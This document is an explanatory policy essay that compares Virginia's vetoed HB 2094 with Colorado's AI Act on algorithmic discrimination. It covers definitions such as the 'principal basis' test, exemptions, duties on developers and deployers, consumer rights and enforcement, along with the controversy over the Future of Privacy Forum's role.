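# The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of Virginia's HB 2094 with Colorado's AI Act

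## What did the Future of Privacy Forum compare, and in what role?

Tatiana Rice, then director of AI legislation at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US think tank on data protection and AI policy, compared Virginia's HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, with Colorado's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act. Both concern AI systems that companies use when they decide whom to hire, teach or lend to. Virginia's legislature passed its bill in February 2025, nine months after Colorado enacted its law. Rice found Virginia's framework "notably narrower in scope while maintaining key structural similarities".

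Those words come from *Victory in Virginia* (2025), an article by the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that had testified for the bill. The article quoted Rice's overall finding and two more sentences, which said that Virginia, unlike Colorado, did not require companies to report to the attorney general or make public disclosures, and that businesses still owed disclosures to the consumers affected. It gave no title for her analysis and called it only "recent". Only the content of those quotations can be attributed to FPF, and they do not show how Rice reached her view or what else she covered. The article appeared on 20 February, the day of the last vote, so it is also unclear which draft she read.

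Neither measure ever applied to companies. Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094 in March 2025. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, after a federal lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026).

### The problem and the vocabulary

Both measures targeted algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful differential treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful impact on it, that results from the use of an AI system. In a well-known case, hospitals used a machine-learning system to recommend care, and it recommended less for black patients because it had learned from historical data in which less money was spent on them. The policy writer Dean Ball described the case in *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, a February 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional that opposed bills of this type. Ball argued that existing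 civil rights and consumer law already covered such harms, and that the new bills added paperwork and risk management to prevent harm before it occurred.

FPF also published the fullest account of how the Colorado Act was meant to work. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) explained the law clause by clause a few weeks after the governor signed it. Most of the Act concerned "high-risk" AI systems, which make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or terms for, things like education, employment, lending, health care, housing or insurance.

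When an employer buys software to score job applications, the firm that built the software is the developer, the employer is the deployer, and hiring is the consequential decision. Under the Colorado Act, the developer had to hand over documentation that summarised the training data and described the system's known limitations and how the firm had tested for bias and tried to reduce it. The employer had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact in writing each year, and tell applicants that it was using the system. A rejected applicant was entitled to the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

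Rice and colleagues likened this split to the one in privacy law between a "controller", which decides how to use personal data, and a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf. The deployer had more responsibility because it dealt with the public and controlled how the system was used. An employer that substantially modified the software, and so created a new risk of discrimination, would also take on a developer's duties.

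The Colorado Act required developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but it did not ban such discrimination outright. Rice and colleagues thought this standard probably ruled out strict liability, so an enforcer would have to consider circumstances and industry standards as well as a bad outcome. They also thought the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had urged legislators to focus on intentional discrimination.

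### From Connecticut to Colorado to Virginia

Rice and colleagues traced the template for Colorado's law to Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, by State Senator James Maroney, which the Colorado sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, followed closely. Connecticut's bill died in 2024, but Colorado's passed on 8 May of that year. Polis signed it on 17 May, with stated reservations about its "complex compliance regime". Colorado was then the only state with such a law, which made it the natural comparison for other states' bills. By February 2025, legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced bills on the same pattern, according to Inside Privacy's *State Legislatures Consider New Wave of 2025 AI Legislation* (2025), which gave Virginia's as its example.

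Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, filed the Virginia bill on 7 January 2025. The action log on the Virginia Public Access Project's page *HB2094* (2025) shows that a House subcommittee backed it 6 to 4 and two full committees each backed it 12 to 10. The House passed it 51 to 47 on 4 February, after its Appropriations Committee had rewritten it and Maldonado had amended it further. A Senate committee then substituted its own text, which the Senate passed 21 to 19 on 19 February. The House accepted that text 52 to 46 on 20 February, making it the final bill.

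Accounts from the time disagree on dates and vote counts, which the action log settles. *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, Andrews's report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, dated the Senate vote to 20 February and gave the House tally as 51 to 47, the count from the first House vote. The Transparency Coalition dated final approval a day early.

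Maldonado told a Senate committee that she had worked on the bill for over a year with "tens and tens of stakeholders", each of whom had won and lost something. Andrews reported that Verizon and the state's broadband association eventually supported the amended version. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation.

### The think tank and its working group

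The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) "does not typically support or oppose particular bills", according to the page of its US legislation team, which Rice now leads. The team explains what proposals would mean in practice and regularly compares texts. In May 2026, for instance, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) compared the Colorado Act with its proposed replacement, provision by provision, in a chart for its members. The policy allows considerable involvement short of endorsement, and in October 2026 FPF submitted comments on Colorado's draft rules for the new law.

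Besides comparing the two measures, FPF convened the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which by October 2024 included more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Maroney chaired the group's steering committee. Rodriguez and Maldonado, who sponsored the two measures that FPF's Rice would compare, were also on it.

The group's influence on the bills is harder to establish. On its web page *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) described itself as a "neutral facilitator". The steering committee chose the topics, and FPF helped to find speakers. Some sessions were open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and their staff, and all had a rule against disclosing who had said what. The group did not aim to advance particular proposals, though members might file bills or publish model legislation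 on their own initiative. However, in an open letter that the IAPP published in December 2024, about sixty members wrote that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and planned to release draft models by early January. Maldonado, Rodriguez and Maroney signed the letter, and Maldonado filed her bill the following month.

FPF had itself claimed some influence for its policymaker working group before that influence became an awkward subject. When Polis signed the Colorado Act, FPF's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems* credited the sponsors' "extensive stakeholder engagement efforts", and included among them the working group FPF had convened the year before. In a 2024 report on state AI bills, FPF also said it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". It did not specify what this engagement involved,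 which could range from answering a legislator's questions to suggesting wording.

### The charge of importing European rules

In February 2025, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, criticized FPF in an op-ed for Fox News (2025). He called it a "government-funded nonprofit" and wrote that nonprofits like it were drafting state bills to continue President Biden's AI agenda. He said FPF had received nearly $5 million in federal money over three fiscal years, and that sponsors with links to FPF had introduced near-identical bills in Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado.

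Ball's version was more careful and better documented. He argued that FPF's role was in many ways to bring European technology regulation to American statehouses, above all the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI by level of risk. His best evidence was that the Virginia bill had the same four exemptions from its "high-risk" category as the European law, in the same order and nearly the same words. The European law exempts, among others, systems that "perform a narrow procedural task" or "improve the result of a previously completed human activity". He also pointed out that almost every lawmaker on the steering committee had introduced a bill of this type, and that some had publicly thanked FPF's staff. He conceded that nobody could say who had led the drafting, but found it hard to believe that FPF had been "an entirely neutral facilitator".

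The matching exemptions are strong evidence that someone who worked on these bills had the European text to hand, though they don't show who. Shared wording does not make two laws equivalent. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), FPF's review of that year's bills, reported that civil society groups had replied that the Colorado and Virginia measures were far narrower than the European one.

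Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), responded on 25 February 2025 in a statement that FPF added to its announcement of the working group. He wrote that FPF "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states" and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in America. He said that over 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector, that the federal grants mentioned in the op-ed paid for work on cross-border data flows and privacy-enhancing technologies, and that FPF had neither sought nor received grants for the working group or other work on state legislation. He also denied that FPF had played any role in the Texas bill, but made no such denial about Virginia's or Colorado's. He announced that FPF would still withdraw from the group so that misperceptions about it did not spread to the rest of FPF's work.

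After the withdrawal, in a Senate Commerce Committee (2025) letter of 7 April, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asserted that FPF had helped develop the Virginia, Texas and Colorado measures. He made the assertion in a footnote without citing drafting records, and he also requested records of FPF's contacts with the group. His claim about the grants was better supported. FPF had announced them as advancing Biden's executive order on AI, and it changed the title of that press release after President Trump revoked the order.

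Several million dollars in federal grants is compatible with a budget that is more than 90% private, so the funding figures are less conclusive than either side implied. The private money also raises a question, because much of it comes from companies that such laws would regulate. Ball listed nearly all of the large technology firms among the working group's funders, but added that he did not claim they supported the bills.

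Rice was connected to the texts she compared through FPF's expanded group. She had spoken for FPF when it announced the group, and experts who wanted to present to its members were told to write to her. The Virginia and Colorado texts were in fact similar, and the group's meetings may help explain why. But FPF had also declared a preference for consistency between states, and Polonetsky defended the group as a way to avoid a "patchwork" of conflicting laws, so a sceptic might expect an FPF analyst to overstate the similarities.

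Rice's judgement that the Virginia bill was narrower is easier to accept because organizations with quite different interests reached it too. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon told its clients in *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* that the bill had "a narrower scope, broader exemptions, and fewer obligations" than Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group that had testified against the bill, considered its narrowness its main fault. EPIC complained in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) that companies would be able to decide for themselves that the law did not apply to them. The Transparency Coalition printed Rice's sentence about the bill's narrowness in an article celebrating its passage.

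## How did Virginia's definitions and exemptions narrow the law's reach?

Most of each measure applied only to companies with "high-risk" AI systems, so the definitions and exemptions are the best test of Rice's finding that Virginia's framework was narrower.

Colorado's wording comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), and Virginia's from the final version of the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025). The bill Maldonado filed also covered "distributors", which put AI systems on the market, and "integrators", which build AI systems into software applications. The House committee substitute printed on 27 January dropped distributors, and the final version dropped integrators as well.

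### Which systems counted as high-risk

Both texts define an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions and recommendations. Colorado's definition covered any "machine-based" system that did this, while Virginia's covered only systems based on machine learning, meaning statistical models built from data. An employer that trained a model on its past hires would have had an AI system in either state. A program that scored applicants by hand-written rules, such as a set number of points for a degree and for each year of experience, would have fallen outside Virginia's definition. Colorado's might have covered it, though a company could have argued that applying fixed rules is not inference. Most products now sold as AI use machine learning, so this difference probably mattered least.

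Colorado's definition of a high-risk system depended on what the system did "when deployed", whatever the developer had intended. Virginia's definition covered only systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one. As the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) explained, if a developer did not intend its product for a high-risk purpose, the product might have escaped the Virginia law even when a customer used it for that purpose.

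The Virginia bill did not specify whose intention counted. Alston & Bird assumed that it was the developer's, and so did the consumer group Consumer Reports (2025) in a letter opposing the bill unless senators amended it. A court might also have considered the deployer's intention, in which case the law would have covered an employer that bought a general text-analysis tool and set it to reject applicants. The software trade association BSA (2024) favored a test of purpose, and in December 2024 it proposed adding one to the Colorado Act's definition of high-risk systems.

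HB 2094 also defined developers more narrowly. Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted that a developer doing business in Colorado could have duties under the Colorado Act even if no company in the state bought or used its system. HB 2094 covered only developers that made their systems available to deployers or consumers in Virginia. Under the Colorado Act, an employer that altered purchased software became a developer if the change created any new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under HB 2094, the new risk generally had to be "material", and ordinary customization for legitimate business reasons did not make the employer a developer.

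### The "principal basis" test

Under Colorado's AI Act, an AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. It was enough for the company to use the output as "a basis" for the decision. Virginia's HB 2094 also required that the output could alter the outcome, but instead of just assisting, the output had to be the "principal basis" for the decision.

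HB 2094 defined the "principal basis" for a decision by what the humans did, rather than by which reason counted most, as in ordinary English. An output was the principal basis if the company used it to make a decision without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human". A score could therefore count far more than anything else in a decision and still not be its principal basis, provided that someone had given it meaningful consideration.

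The "or" in this definition is ambiguous. If both human review and meaningful human consideration had to be missing, any human involvement, however perfunctory, would have taken the system outside the law. If it was enough for one to be missing, a perfunctory sign-off would not have done so, since nobody had given the output meaningful consideration. A decision that no human reviewed has also had no meaningful consideration from one, so the words about meaningful consideration are redundant on the first reading and the words about human review are redundant on the second.

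The law firm Greenberg Traurig seems to have taken the first view. Its *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* described the covered systems as ones that "operate without human oversight". The second view has some support in the bill's closing section, under which courts were to read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly. The definition of "principal basis" was also circular, because it referred to the output of a high-risk system, and whether a system was high-risk could depend on the principal basis test. Because of the veto, no court had to settle these questions.

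On either reading, the phrase "substantial factor" broadened coverage much less in Virginia than in Colorado. Colorado used it to cover systems that advise as well as systems that decide. In Virginia it added little, because a system whose output becomes the decision without real human involvement is already close to one that decides autonomously. Both texts used the phrase, and only its definition differed, although an article in the National Law Review attributed the difference in coverage to Colorado's including "substantial" or "sole" factors.

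The words "specifically intended" and the principal basis test were in the bill as Maldonado filed it, and they remained in the January substitute and the final version, so these limits were not late concessions to industry. Rice's finding therefore holds, at least on the main threshold, whichever of these versions she read.

### Which people and which decisions

The Colorado Act protected any "consumer", defined as any Colorado resident. Virginia's bill protected residents acting "only in an individual or household context" and excluded anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. According to Law360's *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model*, this wording excluded employees from the bill and had already appeared in the state's privacy law.

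But the Virginia bill also listed "access to employment" among its consequential decisions, and lawyers disagreed about how this fit with the bill's definition of a consumer. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) treated the definition as an exemption for employers using AI. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins distinguished applicants from employees. On its reading, the bill covered job applicants because they act for personal reasons and do not yet represent the business. Once hired, they are in an employment context, so the bill probably would not have covered software that tracks their productivity.

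Ogletree Deakins has the stronger argument, because the words "access to employment" would protect hardly anyone if applicants were not consumers. The drafting history also supports its reading. Maldonado's original bill covered decisions about "employment", and the January substitute narrowed this to "access to employment", which suggests that legislators wanted to keep covering hiring but exclude promotion and dismissal.

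| | Colorado Act | Virginia bill |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the decision | Provision, denial, cost or terms | Provision or denial |
| Work | Employment or an employment opportunity | Access to employment |
| Education | Enrollment or an opportunity | Same |
| Financial or lending services | Yes | Yes |
| Health care | Services | Access to services |
| Housing | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Yes | Yes |
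| Legal services | Yes | Yes |
| Essential government services | Yes | No |
| Parole, probation, pardons and other release | No | Yes |
| Marital status | No | Yes |

The first row of the table may be the most important. If a bank's system approved a loan but set a higher interest rate for members of a protected group, the Colorado Act treated that as a consequential decision because it affected the loan's terms. The Virginia bill did not, because the customer had not been denied the loan. The same difference applied to rents and insurance premiums. The House committee removed the words "cost or terms" from Maldonado's original bill in January, though Alston & Bird's comparison attributed them to both measures.

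Virginia's additions would probably have done little for people in the justice system. Only a "person" could be a deployer, and the bill's definition of "person" excluded governments and their political subdivisions. A state parole board that used AI to assess prisoners would therefore have had no duties as a deployer. A firm that sold software only to such boards could have argued that it had no duties either, because the bill defined a developer as someone who supplied deployers or consumers. That leaves private businesses that make such decisions themselves, perhaps under contract, and there can't be many of them. Colorado's Act did not expressly exclude governments, although its deployers also had to be "doing business" in the state.

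### Exempt technologies and narrow tasks

Both texts listed everyday technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, databases and spam filters. Colorado's exclusions did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one, but Virginia's had no such condition. This was a larger difference than the one WilmerHale presented, which was that Virginia's list had nineteen entries to Colorado's eighteen, the extra one being autonomous vehicle technology.

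Ogletree Deakins pointed out that the exclusion for anti-fraud technology without facial recognition would interest employers who receive fake applications for remote jobs. If such a tool wrongly flagged a genuine applicant and the employer rejected them, the tool could lose its exclusion in Colorado because it had contributed to a hiring decision, but would have kept it in Virginia.

Both texts also excluded systems intended for certain limited tasks. Both exempted a "narrow procedural task" without defining it. Both also exempted the detection of patterns in earlier decisions, but Colorado did so only if the system was not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Virginia left out that condition and added two more exemptions, one for improving the result of a completed human activity and one for "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant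 to a consequential decision". The last exemption is very broad, because much of the software that employers, landlords and lenders use could be described as preparing an assessment that somebody else completes.

### Banks, insurers, hospitals and small firms

Colorado treated a bank or credit union as compliant if it was subject to examination under other rules on high-risk AI that were at least about as strict as the Act and required regular audits for discrimination. Virginia's bill also covered mortgage lenders and financial firms' service providers, and required only that some published guidance or regulation apply to their use of high-risk AI. The sentence in the final bill appears to break off after the words "and such guidance or regulations", so legislators may have intended a further condition.

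Colorado's act treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to the state's insurance rules on AI. Virginia's bill would have exempted insurers if a regulator supervised them and could examine them under existing law on unfair discrimination or suitable guidance on AI. Both measures counted insurance decisions as consequential, but few insurers would have had duties under Virginia's bill.

Both measures exempted organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when AI generated a recommendation that a health care provider had to put into effect. Only Colorado also required that the recommendation not be high-risk. Virginia's bill would therefore have exempted a hospital using the system described earlier, which recommended less care for black patients, if a doctor had to put its recommendations into effect. In Colorado, the exemption would probably have failed because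 the recommendations affected access to care. Virginia also exempted HIPAA organizations' administrative and internal cost-control systems, and businesses that provide or facilitate telehealth. Ogletree Deakins called the telehealth exemption partial, but the sentence can also be read as exempting everything a telehealth company does.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon listed further exemptions that Colorado lacked, including those for providing a service a consumer had requested and performing a contract with a consumer. Read literally, these might have exempted most loan and rental applications. A court would probably have resisted that reading because it would have left the law with little effect. The bill also required companies to prove that they qualified for an exemption.

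Small businesses are the main exception to the pattern. The Colorado Act excused deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees from the risk management programme, the impact assessment and the public website statement. To qualify, a firm could not train the system on its own data, had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and had to pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment by the developer. Exempt firms still had to take reasonable care and notify the people affected. Virginia had no equivalent exemption, so a landlord with ten employees and a fully automated tenant-screening tool might well have preferred Colorado's law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon listed the small-business exemption as one Virginia had eliminated, and the National Law Review also described Colorado's treatment of small businesses as more generous.

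### A recruiter and a scoring tool

Suppose an employer with 200 staff buys a machine-learning tool that scores job applicants. A recruiter reads the scores and applications, then decides whom to interview and hire. Under both Virginia's bill and Colorado's act, the tool is an AI system and hiring is a consequential decision. The applicants are also consumers under both, if Ogletree Deakins is right about Virginia's bill.

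Colorado's Act would have applied because the scores assist the recruiter and could change who gets the job, which makes them a substantial factor even with the recruiter's review. The employer's best argument against coverage would have been that scoring is a narrow procedural task, but that is hard to defend for a tool that assesses people's suitability for work.

Virginia's bill would probably not have applied. The recruiter reviewed the scores and considered them meaningfully, so they were not the principal basis for the decision. The developer could add that it sold the tool as an aid to recruiters and did not intend it to decide anything, and that scoring was a preparatory task.

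If the recruiter merely approved the tool's ranking, the result in Colorado would be the same, but in Virginia it would depend on the ambiguous "or". If any human involvement was enough to avoid the principal basis test, clicking "approve" would suffice. If the human consideration had to be meaningful, the ranking would count as the principal basis for the decision. Even then, the employer and the developer could both rely on the words "specifically intended", because the developer had designed the tool for recruiters who would think about its scores. Rubber-stamping alone might therefore not have brought the tool under the law.

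In what may be a more common arrangement, 500 people apply and the recruiter sees only the twenty with the highest scores. No human has considered the other 480, so the score is the principal basis for rejecting them on either reading. The Virginia bill would have been most likely to apply if the developer built the tool to filter applicants this way, although both companies could still have argued that the exemption for preparatory tasks covered it.

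### The loophole objection

EPIC complained that tests like these let companies exempt themselves, and Consumer Reports made the same case in more detail to a Senate committee. It said a developer could avoid the law by marketing its product as "assisting" with decisions, and a deployer could avoid it by convincing itself that the output was not the principal basis for its decisions. The company would then not have to tell consumers about the system, and an enforcer would find it very hard to discover the mistake. Consumer Reports also worried that screening and scoring résumés might count as a narrow procedural task. It mentioned one résumé screener for which the best predictors of job performance were having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared.

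Both groups pointed to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and has a similar threshold. Consumer Reports cited *Null Compliance* (2024), in which Wright and colleagues found very little compliance with that law and attributed this partly to its definition of a substantial factor. This is good evidence that such a threshold leads to few disclosures. It is weaker evidence of evasion, because a company that publishes nothing may be breaking the law or may not be covered by it. Outsiders can't tell which, and that was much of the critics' complaint.

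The final text of Virginia's bill would have required companies to prove that they qualified for the exemptions listed in a separate section, such as those for banks and hospitals. That rule did not cover the principal basis test or the exclusion for narrow tasks, which were in the definitions. This would have narrowed the law's reach further, because a company that considered its tool merely preparatory could have waited for the attorney general to show otherwise. Colorado's burden rule had the same gap, but its broader definitions gave companies fewer ways to use it.

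Consumer Reports asked the committee to adopt Colorado's definitions of a high-risk system and a substantial factor, and to delete all four exemptions for limited tasks. On 16 February, EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America urged senators to fix the same two definitions and to remove the exclusion for people in an employment context. The Senate passed the bill three days later without making any of these changes.

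Supporters of a narrow trigger can reply to critics that it puts the duties where they are most needed, on systems that in effect make the decision. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition came close to this argument when he defended Maldonado's bills as a response to "fully-automated life-altering decisions" that would also give the technology sector clarity. The argument has some force. Colorado's test could catch almost any AI output that a decision-maker reads and takes into account, even if it rarely changes the result. When a recruiter actually weighs the evidence, that person can be held responsible, and older discrimination law already applies. The closing clause of the Virginia bill, archived as AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), preserved all existing legal claims, including those under discrimination law.

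However, the reply defends the narrow trigger without addressing who decides whether a system meets it. Legislators could have kept the principal basis test and still required a company to document, for the attorney general to check, why its system fell outside the test. The bill did not require this, so an employer whose recruiters approved every ranking could have reported nothing, just like an employer whose recruiters read every application.

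## Which duties and enforcement rules did Virginia keep, soften or drop?

Rice's second finding, as the Transparency Coalition quoted it, was that Virginia left out Colorado's requirements for reports to the attorney general and public disclosures but kept disclosures to affected consumers. The final texts confirm that Virginia left out the reports to the attorney general. She was also right about public disclosures by developers, but slightly overstated the change for deployers. Whether she was right about consumers depends on a badly drafted sentence in the Virginia bill.

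### Reports and public statements

Colorado's final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), required developers to warn the attorney general and all known deployers within ninety days if testing showed that a system in use had caused or probably caused algorithmic discrimination. A credible report of discrimination from a deployer triggered the same duty. Deployers that discovered discrimination also had to notify the attorney general within ninety days. The Virginia bill had none of these duties. According to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), a failed 2025 amendment to Colorado's law, SB 318, would have removed the duty to notify the attorney general.

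The Virginia bill did reward some voluntary reports. A company had a defence if it discovered a violation, fixed it within 45 days, and notified the attorney general of the fix with evidence that it had mitigated any harm. It also had to comply with the rest of the law. A company could weigh that defence against the chance that nobody else would notice the problem.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon pointed out that Virginia's developers would not have had to warn other companies either. Suppose a developer learned that a hiring tool it had sold a year earlier marked down older applicants. The bill banned sales without documentation of known risks, so the developer would have had to disclose the problem before selling another copy in Virginia. But it would have had no express duty to warn the employers already using the tool, because it had to update its documents only after substantially modifying the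 tool. The general duty of care might have required a warning, but courts would have had to decide that.

Colorado required developers to publish, on a website or in a public inventory, a summary of the types of high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risk of discrimination. Deployers had to post a similar statement and describe in detail the information they collected and used. Virginia required no such statement from developers, but the final text from the Virginia General Assembly obliged each deployer to provide, "in a manner that is clear and readily available", a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination.

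The bill did not specify who should be able to read this summary, but it was probably meant for the public, because a separate paragraph already covered what deployers owed to individual consumers and Colorado used the same phrase for its website statement. Rice may have thought that deployers owed it only to the consumers affected, and Andrews and Greenberg Traurig also reported that the bill required no public disclosures. Shook, Hardy & Bacon described the change more accurately, as a lighter public notice that companies could publish somewhere other than a website. The summary would have told the public little, because a deployer did not have to name its systems or describe the data it used.

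### The duties that both measures shared

The "key structural similarities" that Rice mentioned are clearest in the main duties. Virginia kept Colorado's duty of reasonable care for both developers and deployers. Both measures also created a rebuttable presumption that a company had used reasonable care if it met the requirements of its section of the law, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. To qualify for the presumption in Colorado, the company also had to follow any rules the attorney general wrote.

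Shook, Hardy & Bacon called this presumption "a bit circular" because a company that had complied with the law had already used reasonable care and did not need it. A court would probably have given the presumption some effect by treating the specific tasks, such as documentation and impact assessments, as evidence of reasonable care. On that reading, the presumption was easier to earn in Virginia, where companies had fewer tasks to perform.

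Both measures required developers to give their customers much the same documents, but Virginia's left out Colorado's summary of the training data and its description of how the developer had checked that data for bias. Virginia's final text does not include the data checks, although Alston & Bird listed them as a duty under both measures. This was a substantial omission, since the hospital system described earlier went wrong because of its training data.

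Both measures required deployers to run a risk management programme. Colorado required them to review and update it regularly, and judged whether it was reasonable partly by the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. Virginia dropped the regular reviews but also the allowance for size, so a small landlord's programme would have had to meet the same standards as a national chain's.

The impact assessments differed mainly in timing. A Colorado deployer had to complete one at least annually and within ninety days of a substantial modification, and had to check each year that the system was not causing discrimination. A Virginia deployer had to complete one before first using the system and before using a "significant update", which, Alston & Bird noted, the bill did not define. An employer that used an unchanged tool for five years might have needed five assessments in Colorado and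 only one in Virginia. Virginia's approach could catch problems before anyone was harmed, but a tool's effects can also change when different people start applying, even without a software update.

Virginia's assessment was more demanding in other ways. It had to cover whether the system was valid and reliable by industry standards, which Colorado did not expressly require. Deployers also had to keep the raw data they used to evaluate the system until at least three years after they stopped deploying it.

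Adam Cappio, a policy analyst at the Transparency Coalition, told Andrews that the bill might shift too many obligations from developers to deployers, though he considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice. The texts partly support his concern, because Virginia's cuts to the developers' duties removed information that a deployer would need to judge a product it had not built.

### Recognised standards and reused assessments

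Both measures used two existing standards to help determine whether a deployer's risk management programme was reasonable. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems.

Virginia gave these standards more weight than Colorado did. If a high-risk system conformed to either standard, to another recognised framework, or to parts of one, the bill presumed that it also met the "related requirements" for developers and deployers. A company that followed the NIST framework could therefore have relied on a presumption that it met those requirements, and then on a second presumption that, by meeting them, it had used reasonable care.

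Colorado had no equivalent to the first presumption. A company there could use a recognised framework as a defence only if it had also found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. Andrews wrote that a company that followed such a framework counted as compliant in both states, which overstates the framework's effect, especially in Colorado. Even in Virginia, the presumption covered only related requirements, so it would probably not have excused a lender from telling a refused applicant the reasons for the decision.

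The Transparency Coalition singled out another labour-saving clause as innovative, though Colorado's Act already had it in almost the same words. The clause let a deployer reuse an impact assessment it had completed for another law if that assessment was "reasonably similar in scope and effect" to the one Virginia required. This would have helped companies operating in both states, but an assessment made for Colorado might have needed an added analysis of validity and reliability, and the company would have had to finish the assessment before using the system in Virginia.

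### What consumers would have learned

Colorado required deployers to tell consumers, before a decision, that a high-risk AI system would make it or be a substantial factor in it. Deployers had to explain the system's purpose in plain language, in every language they normally used with customers, and in a format accessible to people with disabilities.

Virginia's notice was more detailed. It had to describe which personal characteristics the system measured, how it measured them, why they were relevant to the decision, and what part humans played. But a deployer had to give this notice no later than when it used the system "to interact with a consumer". A program that scores tenants' applications in the background arguably does not interact with them, unlike a chatbot that interviews them. If a court had read the words literally, many of the people Rice expected to receive disclosures might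 have received none. The bill's closing section makes that reading less likely, because it listed informing consumers about consequential decisions among the law's purposes.

The larger loss for consumers was in their rights after an unfavourable decision. Colorado gave everyone who received such a decision the rights to reasons, correction and appeal. The reasons had to cover how the AI system contributed to the decision and what data it used. Virginia kept all three rights, but only for decisions based on personal data beyond what the consumer had given the deployer directly.

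Suppose an online lender with no exemption uses a fully automated system that refuses loans to Anna and Ben. The system judges Anna only on her application form, where she entered her income, debts and address. For Ben, it also uses a credit report and spending data that the lender bought. In Colorado both could have demanded reasons, corrected errors and appealed, but in Virginia only Ben could have done so, and his right to correct the data would have depended on the state's existing privacy law.

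This distinction has some logic. Anna knows what she wrote on the form, whereas Ben may never have seen the data that counted against him. But this is a better reason to limit the right to correct data than to limit explanations and appeals. If the system marked Anna down because of her postcode, and most people who live there are black, it could discriminate against her using only what she wrote on the form. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still have entitled her to the lender's reasons, but not to an appeal.

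The limit might have mattered more in hiring, where a tool may score only the résumé an applicant sent. A rejected applicant could have argued that a trait the system inferred from the résumé, such as reliability, was new data she had not provided, and the bill did not settle whether it was. Unlike Colorado's Act, the bill required deployers to send consumers every consequential decision, including favourable ones, "without undue delay".

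### Marking synthetic content

Unlike Colorado's Act, the Virginia bill also required the developer of a high-risk generative AI system to make synthetic content, such as images, audio or video, identifiable as synthetic if the system produced or substantially modified it. The content had to be identifiable from the moment the system generated it, and consumers had to be able to detect that it was synthetic with industry-standard tools or tools that the developer supplied.

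The duty to mark AI-generated content would have applied to very little, though it sounds broad. Shook, Hardy & Bacon expected it to have limited effect because it exempted text and anything unlikely to mislead a reasonable person. The restriction to high-risk systems narrowed it much further. An ordinary image generator is not intended to make consequential decisions, so its developer would have had no duty to mark the pictures. The clause might have covered a realistic video avatar that interviewed job applicants and automatically rejected some of them, but few products combine these functions.

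Unlike Virginia's bill, Colorado's Act included a duty to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. Alston & Bird thought it unclear whether that duty applied to companies using ordinary chatbots, because the Act defined a deployer as someone who used a high-risk system.

### Enforcement and penalties

| | Colorado Act | Virginia bill |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
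| Private lawsuits under the law | No | No |
| Power to write rules | Yes | Not expressly |
| Access to company documents | On request | When relevant to an investigation |
| Civil investigative demand | Not needed for the documents above | Available with reasonable cause to suspect a violation |
| Right to cure after official notice | None | 45 days, if the attorney general allows it |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly | $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful, plus legal costs |

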